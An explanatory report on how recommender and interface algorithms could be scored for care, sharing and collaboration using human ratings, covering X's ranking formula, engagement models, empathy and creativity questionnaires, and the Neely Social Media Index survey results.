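# Measuring human-centred qualities of recommendation and interface algorithms with human ratings

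## What do these algorithms do, and what is a rating?

A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill social media feeds, pick the next song or video on streaming services, and arrange news pages and online shops. An interface algorithm controls what a product shows and how it responds, including which prompts appear, when a notification arrives, whether the next video starts automatically, and what a chat assistant writes back. Together, these algorithms determine much of what people see on a screen and what they are prompted to do next.

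Most recommenders rely on engagement, meaning behaviour that the platform records during use, such as clicks, watch time, comments and reshares. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, platforms and civil society groups, defines engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or another party. The alternative is a human rating, which is a judgement a person gives when asked, through a survey, a star rating, a thumbs up or down, or a paid labelling task. With enough ratings, it might be possible to score an algorithm on qualities such as care, sharing and support for collaboration. Nobody can observe care directly, so the makers of a score have to count something else in its place. The quality they want to capture is called a construct, and what they count is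 a proxy.

### One post's way through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published large parts of its ranking code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version. The post is a reply by a paid blue-checkmark account that the viewer does not follow.

When the viewer opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The rest, including this reply, come from about 35 sources outside that network. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, and posts the viewer has already seen. The system then adds information to each remaining post, such as the author's verification status and a measure of how well the post fits the viewer's interests. A machine-learning model uses this information to predict 15 probabilities, including the probability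 that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Because our post is a reply and comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, two further multipliers of 0.75 reduce its score to about 56% of that sum, at least under the code's default settings. More filters may follow, and then the highest-scoring posts go into the feed alongside advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

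Other platforms differ in detail, but Stray and colleagues describe the same basic steps across the industry: moderating content, selecting candidate items, ranking them, and often adjusting the whole list at the end so that one topic or source does not fill it.

The weighted sum matters most here. Written out, it is:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(repost) × P(repost) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probabilities from setting the weights. The estimates are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the weight of a reply was down to 5.

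Take three invented posts with invented probabilities, ignore every reaction except replies and likes, and hold the weight of a like at 0.5.

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel about parking | 4% | 5% | 0.565 (first) | 0.225 (third) |
| A neighbour asks for help moving a sofa | 3% | 25% | 0.530 (second) | 0.275 (second) |
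| A photograph of a newborn | 2% | 45% | 0.495 (third) | 0.325 (first) |

The order reverses, although the posts, the viewer and the forecasts are the same in both columns. (And neither column has a term for whether anybody came to carry the sofa.)

The example exaggerates how much the weights matter. Each step down the table lowers the chance of a reply by one percentage point and raises the chance of a like by twenty. The old weights count a reply as much as 27 likes and the new ones as much as 10, so each step lowers a post's score under the old weights and raises it under the new ones. When Li and Gao put the new weights into their reconstruction of X's ranking and ran it on posts about the 2024 election, the order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one. Changing the weights can overturn the order of a feed, but this change probably did so in few feeds.

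Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of people who already have. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, uses this point to dispute a claim that had spread online, that one report of a post cancels 468 likes. That figure comes from dividing the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. If that reading is right, a weight combines how much the platform values an action with a correction for how often people perform it. The same caution applies to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), which has a similar ratio in its title.

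Outsiders rarely see such numbers. Bekavac and Mayer found all 30 ranking weights set to zero in the 2025 code, because the working values were in a separate configuration. Platforms also adjust the weights often, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Even the 2026 release left out the systems that use Grok, X's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

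### What an interface algorithm decides

Suppose someone is at dinner when a friend comments on their photograph. A notification algorithm decides whether to interrupt them, when, and with what wording. It could send the notification immediately, save it for an evening summary, or wait until they are most likely to open the app. It can also choose what to announce. Bekavac and Mayer report that the notification service in X's code still calls a 2023 component that, by default, places posts from accounts with the paid checkmark first.

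Autoplay determines whether the software starts another video when one ends or waits for the user. The same videos are available in both cases, but the user must act to stop watching when autoplay is on and to keep watching when it is off.

A chat assistant chooses what to say in a reply rather than how to sort a feed. If a person writes that they have fallen out with their sister, the assistant might draft an apology, ask what happened, suggest calling her, or end with a question that keeps the conversation going. All four replies could be accurate and polite, but they steer the person towards quite different actions.

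This makes interface algorithms harder to rate. A rater can judge a post more or less on its own, but to judge the timing of a notification or the question at the end of a reply, the rater needs to know what the user was doing and what they did next.

### Three kinds of evidence

Platforms learn about people from three sources, in the account of Stray and colleagues: behaviour, surveys and annotation.

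Behavioural data is a by-product of use, so each extra click costs almost nothing to collect, and there are many orders of magnitude more of it than of any other kind of data. Collecting it takes away some of users' privacy. It also doesn't show why people acted as they did. Time spent on an item is a common stand-in for satisfaction, but it varies with whether the item was the first one clicked in a list and with who is reading. If older people read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate how satisfied they are.

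Platforms can also ask users directly through surveys. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks people to rate videos it recommended earlier. Users have limited patience for surveys, so a platform surveys only a very small fraction of them. The answers also vary with the wording and context of the question. People tend to give answers that others would approve of, which is an obvious worry for a question about kindness. Demographic groups differ in how they use the same scale, and some respondents click through without reading.

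Annotation means asking people to label items. Most annotators are paid raters who label examples of, say, hate speech, but editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate each of its stories for importance, public service value and lifespan. Labels cost money, so their number is limited, and some labelling work may harm annotators' mental health. Labels can be noisy or biased depending on who the annotators are, coverage is uneven, and the meaning of a label can change over the years. Annotators also judge an item without knowing what it meant to the person who received it.

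Stray and colleagues classify thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as behaviour because people make them during ordinary use, but each click is also a rating because it answers a question about the item.

Companies mix these sources, commonly by surveying a few users, training a model to predict their answers from their behaviour, and applying the predictions to everyone. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs one example from Facebook's public statements. The company asked a panel of thousands which content they had found most meaningful, used the answers to train a model of "meaningful interactions", and added the model's predictions to the News Feed ranking in 2018. A score made this way covers every user, but it is a guess about what people would say if asked.

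Platforms usually try out a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups on whatever measures they have chosen. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference too large for chance to explain is an effect of the change.

### Why behaviour is a poor guide to what people value

Engagement does not always show what people want. A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. This is a problem for the usual defence of engagement, which is that people show what they want by what they do. Economists call this revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the problem formally. In the model, even a platform that aims only to make its users happy can fail if it relies on engagement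 to learn what they want.

In the model each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After any item, there is a probability *p* that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and after each item that interest survives with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has two phases. While interest lasts, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that, impulse alone keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items, and each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding up:

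expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self sees this coming and the user stays away altogether.

For example, let W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The average session is five items long and the benefit is 2.5. The platform then changes its content, and the average session grows to seven items. The new content may hold people's interest for longer, in which case q rises to 6/7 and the benefit rises to 3.5. Or people may merely find it harder to stop, in which case p rises to 2/3 and the benefit falls to 0.5. The platform records an average of seven items either way. An A/B test would correctly establish that the change lengthened sessions, but the platform could not tell from the result which of the two had happened.

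If the platform takes the second path a little further, to p = 3/4, the user loses more in the impulsive phase than they gain from the rest of the session. The user then quits, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only this "moreishness" varies, the content that maximises session length gives the user zero benefit.

The same equations cover a lack of alternatives. Content worth 0.6 per item attracts nobody whose time is worth 1. But someone on a dull night shift, whose time is worth only 0.5 (W = 0.5), will turn up and stay for all five items, and their records will look just like those of someone enjoying much better content. The model fits habit less well because it treats every session alike, whereas a habit depends on past use. Kleinberg and colleagues note that formal models of addiction include effects of past consumption, which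 their model leaves out.

The argument takes the reflective self's view as the true one, and a person who likes an idle hour of videos might reasonably object. It also does not imply that engagement is bad in itself. Where more compelling items are also more valuable, session length and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. Under the model, a platform cannot tell from session length alone whether it has passed that point. How often platforms have passed it is an empirical question.

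Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, who were surveyed on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with those from accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts at odds with a user's stated values than posts in line with them. The researchers' explanation is that people react to what offends them and the system counts those reactions as interest. That is plausible, but stated values are also an imperfect measure of what people want to see, since many want to know what their opponents are saying.

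Some signals are probably worse than others. Narayanan was pleased to see no sign that Twitter's 2023 formula predicted whether a user would pause over a post, because rewarding pauses amplifies content that people can't help staring at. According to JOPR's reading, the 2026 formula does reward predicted viewing time, at 0.004 per second, so about two minutes of predicted viewing adds as much as a like predicted with certainty.

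These are reasons to ask people, but their answers are not necessarily reliable or valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, whether over time, across raters or across wordings of a question. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is meant to measure. A "care" score built from survey answers would lack validity if the answers mostly reflected how much people liked the app.

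## What would care, sharing and collaboration mean in an algorithm?

A "care" score might describe an algorithm's design, the items it shows, the exchanges between its users, the impression it leaves on a user, or its later effect on that user. An algorithm can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the score means little unless its makers say which one it describes.

### Five things a score might describe

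Suppose Ruth has just come home from hospital. She writes in her neighbourhood's online group that she can't stand long enough to cook.

If "caring" describes the design, the care strictly speaking belongs to the engineers and depends on what they built. They may have written a rule that shows requests for help to members who live nearby, or one that holds back notifications at night so that Ruth can sleep. Anyone with access to the code could check this without asking Ruth.

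If "caring" describes the items, it is a property of posts and replies. One measure is how many of those Ruth sees are kind or contain sound advice. Paid raters can label them, as can software such as classifiers that score comments for compassion.

The exchange between people is what Ruth and her neighbours do for one another. Someone may bring her soup, or forty people may press a heart without anyone bringing soup. Much of this happens away from the screen, so researchers have to ask people about it. The Neely index, a survey of American adults about their experiences online, comes close to measuring this exchange with its question on meaningful connection with others.

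An automatic message ("Rest up, Ruth! We're thinking of you") might make Ruth feel that the app looks after her, even though no neighbour was involved.

The later effect is the difference between how Ruth is doing in a month and how she would have been doing otherwise. She will probably be less tired by then anyway, because people recover, so measuring the effect requires an A/B test or something like it.

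Sharing and collaboration divide up in the same way.

| What the score describes | Care | Sharing | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design | A rule sends requests for help to people nearby | The app has a list of things to lend | Several people can edit one cooking rota |
| The items shown | Kind replies and sound advice | Offers of tools, lifts and know-how | Calls for volunteers |
| The exchange between people | A neighbour brings soup | A ladder changes hands | Six people cook on six evenings |
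| The user's impression | "This app looks after me" | "People here are generous" | "It was easy to work together" |
| The later effect | Ruth is less lonely than she would have been | More households have what they need | The group can organise the next rota faster |

People would rate the items in a feed of touching stories about strangers highly, but the feed might do nothing for Ruth. Nobody would find the message "12 Mill Lane needs supper on Tuesday, can you cook?" warm, but sending it to her neighbours might get supper cooked. A company can change a rule in an afternoon, whereas Ruth's loneliness also depends on her family, her health and the weather. Yet people usually want a care score because of the later effect on someone like Ruth.

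With a chat assistant, the items are the assistant's own replies, and there may be no exchange between people. Ruth could feel comforted after an evening discussing her recovery with an assistant, but still have no supper.

### A table of 31 values

Stray and colleagues drew up a table of 31 values that a recommender might serve. They began with four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC user research project, and two lists from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, one on well-being measures and the other on ethical design. They then added a philosopher's list of virtues for a technological age, the feminist ethic of care, and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. They also added a few entries by hand to cover known problems with recommenders, such as polarisation.

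Partnership on AI then surveyed about 40 people from its member organisations. Each chose a type of recommender, such as a news aggregator, and rated how important each value was for it. The same people discussed the values in small groups at a workshop, and the team then revised the list and its definitions. The list mostly reflects the judgement of people who work on these systems, and Stray and colleagues do not claim it is complete or universal.

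Each row of the table gives a value, an interpretation, an example indicator and an example of a design that might help. The indicator for "care, compassion, empathy" is the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire that the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright published in 2004 in a study of adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism. People say how much they agree with statements such as "I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes".

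The questionnaire is about Ruth herself, so a high score shows that she is empathic, or believes she is, but is not evidence about the app on her phone. Averaging over all users does not help, because an app popular with hospice nurses would score well however it treated them. To learn something about the algorithm, a platform would have to run an A/B test of two feeds and compare the scores some months later. Even then, it would learn whether a feed makes its users more empathic, not whether anybody cared for them. The questionnaire's statements also describe fairly stable traits, so a change of feed might not affect the answers much.

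The row's example design is best practice in suicide prevention, which aims to protect the user. A platform could follow that practice perfectly without changing anyone's Empathy Quotient, because the indicator measures the care that users feel for others.

Stray and colleagues offer the indicators only as examples and warn that measures from social science may need refining before they suit a recommender. Some rows fit better, such as the one for control, where the suggested statement, "I feel in control of my news feed", is at least about the feed.

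Neither sharing nor collaboration has its own row in the table. The closest rows are "connection", whose indicators include a scale of perceived social support, and "community, belonging", for which one suggested measure is the number of donations to charity in a month. Someone could score highly on both without ever lending anything to a neighbour or working with one.

### Who judges whether care succeeded?

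The ethic of care is a tradition in moral philosophy, largely feminist in origin, that starts from relationships and people's responsibilities to particular others, and gives less prominence to general rules. On this view, the person receiving care helps to judge whether it succeeded. If Ruth can't digest milk and her neighbour brings her cream of mushroom soup, the neighbour has been kind and has gone to some trouble, but Ruth, rather than the neighbour, knows that the care has partly failed.

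This affects whose ratings should count. A paid rater who reads the neighbour's message ("Soup on your doorstep!") would probably label it as caring, but Ruth's own rating has more authority. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, makes a related point about how developers train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, crowd-workers compare pairs of answers, developers train a model to predict the workers' preferences, and they then train the assistant to produce answers that the model rates highly. Christian calls the result roughly a third-person form of care, because the user gets whatever a focus group would most approve of.

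He contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what a person does, infers the goal, and adopts it. This resembles how carers take on the aims of the person in their charge, but it has obvious limits. The system has to learn from what people can show it, which disadvantages small children and old people who can barely move. Much good care is help nobody asked for. Carers, especially parents, also often refuse what the other person wants.

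The last of these is a reason not to rely only on the recipient's rating. Stray and colleagues describe a hard case in which a user asks for dieting videos, the platform can infer that the user has an eating disorder, and research shows that such videos harm people with eating disorders. If the platform withholds the videos, the user may rate it poorly that evening and well a year later, or the platform may have misjudged the user and deserve the poor rating. The ethic of care doesn't settle which is true, but it is a reason to ask the user again once they have had time to see how things turned out.

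Christian also concludes from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) that care requires accepting the cared-for as they are. In the story, a machine provides everyone with food, clothing and medical care, but infants who seem likely to grow too strong are killed at birth on the grounds that they could never be happy with the life it provides. A care score can have a similar fault. When unhappy users leave an app, a survey of those who remain will show a higher average even though nobody is better cared for. The score therefore needs to include people who have recently left.

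A more basic objection is that software can only seem to care. Caring about Ruth includes minding what happens to her, which a sorting formula doesn't do. That seems right about the formula, but most of the table above doesn't depend on the formula caring. When a neighbour brings soup, the neighbour is the one who cares, and the recommender only helped the two of them find each other. A rule that keeps notifications quiet at night reflects the concern of whoever wrote it.

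The objection is much stronger for impressions, especially of a chat assistant, whose warmth may have no person behind it. If Ruth believes that an assistant goes on worrying about her after a chat ends, she is mistaken, and a high rating for care might then reflect an illusion. It is more honest to call such a score a measure of perceived care, which is close to what one group of researchers did for empathy.

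### The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale

In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how empathic people find an interactive system, such as a chatbot or social robot. Earlier researchers had mostly reworded questionnaires about human empathy. The team thought this was unreliable, partly because those questionnaires often assume an ability to feel, which a system might lack or people might not believe it has.

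The researchers interviewed 18 experts with backgrounds in human–computer interaction or psychology and turned the interviews into 100 statements. Eight other experts rated the relevance of each statement, and the researchers dropped 55 based on these ratings. A focus group removed nine more and added two reworded ones, which left 38.

The team then gave each of 324 people one of 18 short scenarios, as text and audio, and asked them to imagine using the system in it. The scenarios came in pairs: in one version the system acknowledged the user's mood, expressed emotion and offered support, and in the other it did a similar job in a businesslike way. Participants rated the system on all 38 statements, using sliders from 0 to 100. The team used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to cut the list to 12, then cut it to ten after further analysis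 with new participants. In all, 396 more people took part in checking the scale, using four video scenarios.

Six of the ten statements form a factor called Emotional Responsiveness. They cover whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathised, showed interest in the user, and helped the user cope with an emotional situation. The other four form a factor called Understanding and Trust. They cover whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it.

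The factor analysis removed "The system cared about me" from the 38 statements, along with statements about kindness, respect and caring for the user's well-being. A statement can drop out simply because it overlaps with others, so this doesn't show that care is unrelated to empathy. But the finished scale doesn't mention care by name, which matters to anyone who wants a care score. The expert ratings had already removed statements about whether the system relieved loneliness, improved well-being or tried to manipulate the user. Those cuts were reasonable for a scale of perceived empathy, but a manipulative assistant could still score very well on the ten statements that remain.

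*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale is internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.956 for the English version and 0.944 for a new Chinese one. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different statements are related, and its maximum is 1. The scale's two factors are also strongly correlated, at 0.85 in the English-speaking sample and 0.94 in the Chinese one. A two-factor model still fits the answers better than a one-factor model, but the gain is small in Chinese, and people may be reporting something close to a single overall impression.

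The translation study also revealed a problem with comparing scores across countries. It compared 200 people in mainland China with an existing sample of 200 who had answered in English. Each person watched one of four videos, which showed an empathic game robot, an empathic voice assistant for work, or a plain app for one of those two purposes. The two samples rated the empathic systems about equally, but the Chinese participants' median ratings of the plain apps were far higher, by as much as 52 points out of 100 on Emotional Responsiveness. The Chinese participants may have avoided the bottom end of the sliders, a habit earlier research has found among Chinese respondents. The two groups may also interpret an absence of warmth differently, and different companies recruited them. The data can't separate these explanations. If a company ranked its products by raw scores, the ranking could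 easily reflect differences between its customers rather than its products.

In both studies, people imagined or watched someone else's encounter with a system rather than using one themselves over time. *Watching AI Think* (2026) applied the scale to conversations with chatbots and varied the "thinking" that the chatbot displayed. Emotional Responsiveness averaged 49.1 when that text was emotionally supportive, 39.2 when it stressed expertise and 35.2 when there was none. The overall empathy score was about ten points higher with supportive thinking than with none. Conversations about feelings also scored about nine points higher on Emotional Responsiveness than conversations about habits. The score therefore depends on both what the system displays and what people discuss, so a fair comparison between two assistants requires similar conversations.

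### What counts as sharing?

On a social platform, sharing a post usually means pressing a button that copies it to other people. X's formula includes a weight for this action, and Facebook has given reshares extra weight in its ranking. The button takes its name from the older practice of sharing knowledge, goods or support.

Resharing a post takes a second, and the person who does it gives nothing up. Older forms of sharing and care require more. Someone who lends a ladder has no ladder until it comes back. Someone who explains to a neighbour how to bleed a radiator keeps the knowledge but gives up half an hour, and someone who sits with a friend for an afternoon gives up the afternoon. Each of these older acts is meant to make another person better off.

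A reshare can have that point too. A neighbour who passes on a warning that the water will be off until six is sharing knowledge in the full sense. It is hard to see who benefits when someone passes on a video of a stranger falling over, and a post about Ruth's diagnosis should perhaps not be reshared at all. A platform that counts reshares adds all three together. It also misses the loan of the ladder, because lending seldom involves pressing "share".

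Research on recommenders sometimes uses "sharing" in a third sense, as evidence that the sharer has benefited. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, separate values, which are a person's general standards, from goals, which make the values specific, and measures, which show whether the goals have been met. In their example of an imaginary music service, the listener's goals are enjoyment, well-being and personal development, and the measures include ratings, reviews, knowledge of music and sharing. This use of sharing is reasonable, since people do pass on songs they like, but it leaves out the benefit to the friend who receives the song, which was the whole purpose of sharing in the older sense.

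The same paper calls people in the friend's position downstream stakeholders, meaning people affected by what a recommender's users choose. One of its examples is a system that suggests children's books to teachers, where the children are downstream. When a neighbourhood app helps someone lend a ladder, the borrower is downstream and may not use the app at all, so a survey shown only to the lender will miss them.

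To measure sharing in the fuller sense, researchers would have to ask both givers and receivers. A neighbourhood group could ask its members how many things they had lent to other members in the past month, and how many they had borrowed. Every loan inside the group has one lender and one borrower, so if everyone answers accurately the two totals must match. If 100 members report 60 loans made and 35 received, at least one total is wrong, and it would be natural to suspect the number of loans made, since lending is more flattering to report. Few questions about prosocial behaviour can be checked this way. The check works less well for support, because the receiver may not count as support what the giver remembers as support.

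### Collaboration and the Creativity Support Index

Collaboration already has an established questionnaire, although it was designed for creative software. In *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, Cherry and Latulipe (2014) wanted to know how well a tool helps people make things. They asked users because timing a task, which works for form letters, is no use for creative work such as short stories. They modelled their index on NASA's Task Load Index, a survey of how demanding a task is. During its development, the index was used in studies of 13 tools with more than 120 participants.

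The index has six factors: collaboration, enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion, and whether the results were worth the effort. After using a tool, people rate two statements for each factor from 0 to 10, which gives the factor a score out of 20. Researchers can also check reliability by comparing the two answers, which should be similar.

People then say which factors matter for the task. They see every possible pair of factors, 15 pairs in all, and choose one from each to complete the sentence "When doing this task, it's most important that I'm able to…". The options include "Work with other people". In the index's own software each pair has a page to itself, because Cherry and Latulipe suspected that people who saw all of NASA's pairs in one list were clicking down it without thinking. The number of times a person chooses a factor, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The calculation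 is then:

index = (sum of each factor's score × its weight) / 3

The weights always add up to 15, so the largest possible sum is 20 × 15 = 300, and dividing by 3 puts the index on a scale from 0 to 100.

Two people could use the same tool and give it identical ratings even if one cares most about working with others and the other has the opposite priorities.

| Factor | Score out of 20 | First person's weight | Score × weight | Second person's weight | Score × weight |
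|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 14 | 5 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | 16 | 4 | 64 | 1 | 16 |
| Exploration | 12 | 3 | 36 | 2 | 24 |
| Expressiveness | 10 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Immersion | 12 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Results worth effort | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Sum | | 15 | 202 | 15 | 158 |
| Index (sum divided by 3) | | | **67.3** | | **52.7** |

The tool loses almost 15 points even though the two people agree about all of its qualities. This is right for the index's original purpose, because a tool that is pleasant to use but gives poor results serves the second person worse.

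The index is not a score for collaboration, though, because collaboration supplies at most a third of it, and nothing if a person never chooses "Work with other people". Such a person could give a perfect 100 to a tool that allows no contact with anybody. The second person's collaboration rating could fall from 14 to 0 and the index would still be 52.7. Anyone interested in collaboration should report that rating, here 14 out of 20, separately.

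The two statements behind that 14 are that the tool let other people work with the user easily, and that it was easy to share ideas and designs with others inside the tool. The collaboration measure therefore already includes some knowledge sharing. Because both statements are about ease, the ratings record a user's impression of what the design allows. They don't show whether anyone worked together, whether the work was fairly divided, or whether the result was good. Cherry and Latulipe ran a final study to check that the index reflects support for collaboration where a task calls for it.

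The index would be hard to apply to a recommender because it assumes that the person has just finished a task, and somebody scrolling through a feed has no clear task. It would suit a neighbourhood group better. Ruth's neighbours could rate the app after using it to organise a week of suppers, then rate a group chat after using that for the following week. Cherry and Latulipe point out that a result from NASA's survey reflects the task, the tool and the person together, so one person's score means little alone, and comparisons need similar people doing the same task. Their own index has the same structure and probably the same limitation. A platform's collaboration score of 14 is therefore incomplete without a description of who used the platform and what they were trying to do.

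### What existing frameworks for recommenders measure

Researchers have also built questionnaires specifically for recommenders. A well-known one is ResQue, which Pu, Chen and Hu published in 2011. Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, describes it as 32 questions on the quality of the recommendations, the adequacy of the interface, and what users intend to do next. The answers are mostly one user's impressions of one system.

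HELM is Mehta's framework for evaluating recommenders built on large language models, the technology behind chat assistants. It has five dimensions: intent alignment, explanation quality, interaction naturalness, trust and transparency, and fairness and diversity. Each dimension contains four narrower constructs. Intent alignment, for example, includes whether the system identified preferences the user hadn't stated. Experts rate most constructs from 1 to 5, and automatic measures supplement their ratings.

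The overall score is the geometric mean of the five dimensions, which is the fifth root of their product. This limits how much high marks elsewhere can make up for one bad failing. A system with four 5s and a 1 has an average of 4.2 but a geometric mean of 3.6. The Creativity Support Index takes nearly the opposite approach by letting each user reduce a factor's weight to zero. Anyone combining care, sharing and collaboration into one number would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice could change which product ranked first.

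Mehta tried HELM on 847 invented requests for films, books and restaurants, with 12 experts as raters. The experts rated explanations by GPT-4, now an old model, as more faithful to the facts than a simpler system's template-based ones, by 4.02 to 3.78. But an automatic check against the items' records found GPT-4's explanations 81.7% accurate and the template-based ones 97.1%. Even trained raters apparently mistook fluent writing for accuracy, and they could plausibly mistake it for care too. A system that chose items at random got the highest mark for fairness and diversity, 3.91.

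Mehta reports agreement between raters of 0.78 to 0.87, which would normally count as good. These figures need caution because at most 113 of the 847 requests can have had a second rater. The 12 experts each rated 70 to 80 requests, giving 840 to 960 ratings in total.

Neither framework has a dimension for care, sharing or collaboration. HELM comes nearest to care in its ratings of whether a recommendation serves the user's real purpose and whether the system adapts its tone to the user. Its fairness dimension covers equal treatment for groups of users and suppliers of items, but doesn't cover what people do for one another. For one of Mehta's sample requests, a "date night movie", the experts rate how well the system understood the person who asked, without consulting that person's date.

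## What do users' own ratings show?

Most of the questionnaires described so far come from studies in which people watched a video, imagined a scenario or tried out a tool for the researchers. The Neely Social Media Index instead scores services people already use, from YouTube to text messages. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California (USC) launched it in 2023. Technology companies usually keep such data to themselves, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Introduces First-of-its-Kind Social Media Index*, so outsiders could hardly compare one service with another.

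### The Neely Social Media Index

The respondents belong to the Understanding America Study, a panel of about 15,000 people who answer surveys online. The study's staff pick people at random using postal codes, don't accept volunteers, and provide free internet access to anyone without it. This makes the panel much more representative than a survey inside an app, which reaches only the app's current users, or an open web poll, which attracts people who enjoy giving their opinion. The first wave surveyed 1,965 adults from March to May 2023.

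Respondents say which services they use and then answer four yes-or-no questions about each one, covering the past four weeks:

- Did you see or go through anything there that affected you badly?
- Did you come across anything there that you'd call bad for the world, such as misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive content?
- Did you feel a meaningful connection with other people there, for example by exchanging emotional support?
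- Did you learn anything there that was useful or helped you understand something important?

A service's score on each question is the percentage of its users who say yes. The table's figures for the first wave come from the Neely Center's *Social Media Index*, and those for the sixth, which ended in January 2025, come from Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*.

| Question | Highest in spring 2023 | Lowest in spring 2023 | Highest in the wave to January 2025 |
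|---|---|---|---|
| Affected me badly | Nextdoor 26.1%, Twitter 21.2% | LinkedIn 1.6%, FaceTime 2% | X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook |
| Bad for the world | Twitter 31.3%, Facebook 27.7% | FaceTime 1.8%, LinkedIn 2% | X 33%, Facebook 25% |
| Meaningful connection | Text messages 47.5%, FaceTime 45.4% | Pinterest 4.1%, YouTube 8.7% | WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messages, each over half |
| Learned something | YouTube 47.9%, Pinterest 34.7% | Snapchat 3.5%, online gaming 5% | YouTube 50.9%, with Reddit in a statistical tie |

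The rankings were fairly stable over those two years, although some scores moved a lot. The share of Reddit users who had learned something rose by 19.6 percentage points, and the share of WhatsApp users who had felt a meaningful connection rose by 11.6. On the "bad for the world" question, no service's score changed by more than its margin of error.

A service can do very well on one question and badly on another. Pinterest had the fewest users reporting that something had affected them badly and was near the top for learning, but it was among the lowest for connection. Motyl finds the low connection score unsurprising, since Pinterest puts little emphasis on users talking to each other. Averaging the four scores would hide this difference, and the connection question alone would be a better measure of care or support.

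As in the United States, X and Facebook users in a Polish survey reported the most negative experiences, and YouTube users reported the most learning (listed among the project's reports in Motyl, *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices*).

But a differently worded question can give a different result. The Angus Reid Institute's *The State of Social* (April 2026) reported that 28% of Canadian Facebook users disliked using Facebook, and the same share of Canadian Twitter users disliked using Twitter. The Neely figures showed an eight-point gap between the two services, but they came from a different country and year. The Angus Reid survey also found that 74% of Canadians thought social media companies had a net negative effect on society. By comparison, Motyl's *What on social media is bad for the world?* (2024) reported that about one in three American adults had come across content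 they considered bad for the world on any service in the previous four weeks.

The Canadians gave a general opinion, which can draw on news reports and conversation as well as their own experience. General beliefs about social media can be badly wrong. Tech Newsday's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds* (2025) describes a survey in which Angela Lee, Eric Neumann and colleagues asked 1,090 American adults how many users post highly toxic comments or share false information. The respondents' estimates were far higher than the figures in existing platform data. The Neely survey's questions about people's own past four weeks should be less prone to this error, which is a good reason to use its wording.

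### Why these figures can't isolate an algorithm

Users gave the highest scores for connection to services where recommenders do the least, such as FaceTime, where people decide for themselves whom to call. But people mostly use YouTube to watch videos and FaceTime to see people they know, so these scores don't show that removing YouTube's recommender would make its users feel closer to each other.

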